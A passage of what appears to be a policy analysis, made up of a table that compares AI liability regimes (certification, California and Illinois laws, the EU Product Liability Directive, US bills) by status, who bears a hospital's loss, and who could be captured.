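The table compares the designs, using the hospital's loss wherever the design could apply to it.

| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who supplies the knowledge | Who bears the loss | Who can be captured |
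|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's certification | Proposal | Competing private certifiers | The victim, if a user misused the model and can't pay | Certifiers, which need clients, and the commission |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; auditor criteria due by 2028, register by 2029 | Auditors, then both sides' experts in court | The developer if a jury finds it careless, otherwise the hospital | Auditors, whom developers choose and pay |
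| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | The developer, whose own framework the auditor checks | The developer if a jury finds it careless, otherwise the hospital | Auditors, and the attorney general who enforces the act |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | The developer, under a court's order | The developer for a patient's injury from a defect; the directive leaves the servers to national law | National legislators, who can restrict the developer's defences |
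| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Both sides, through discovery | The developer if the agent was defective or its design careless | Congress, which hears from AI companies and plaintiffs' lawyers |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill | Prosecutors and both sides' experts | The developer if its safeguards were unreasonable | Attorneys general, who choose which cases to bring |
| Senate draft | No text public in September | Developers, with federal officials checking | Unsettled; the hospital, if the law removes state tort claims | The Commerce Department, with no state law behind it |
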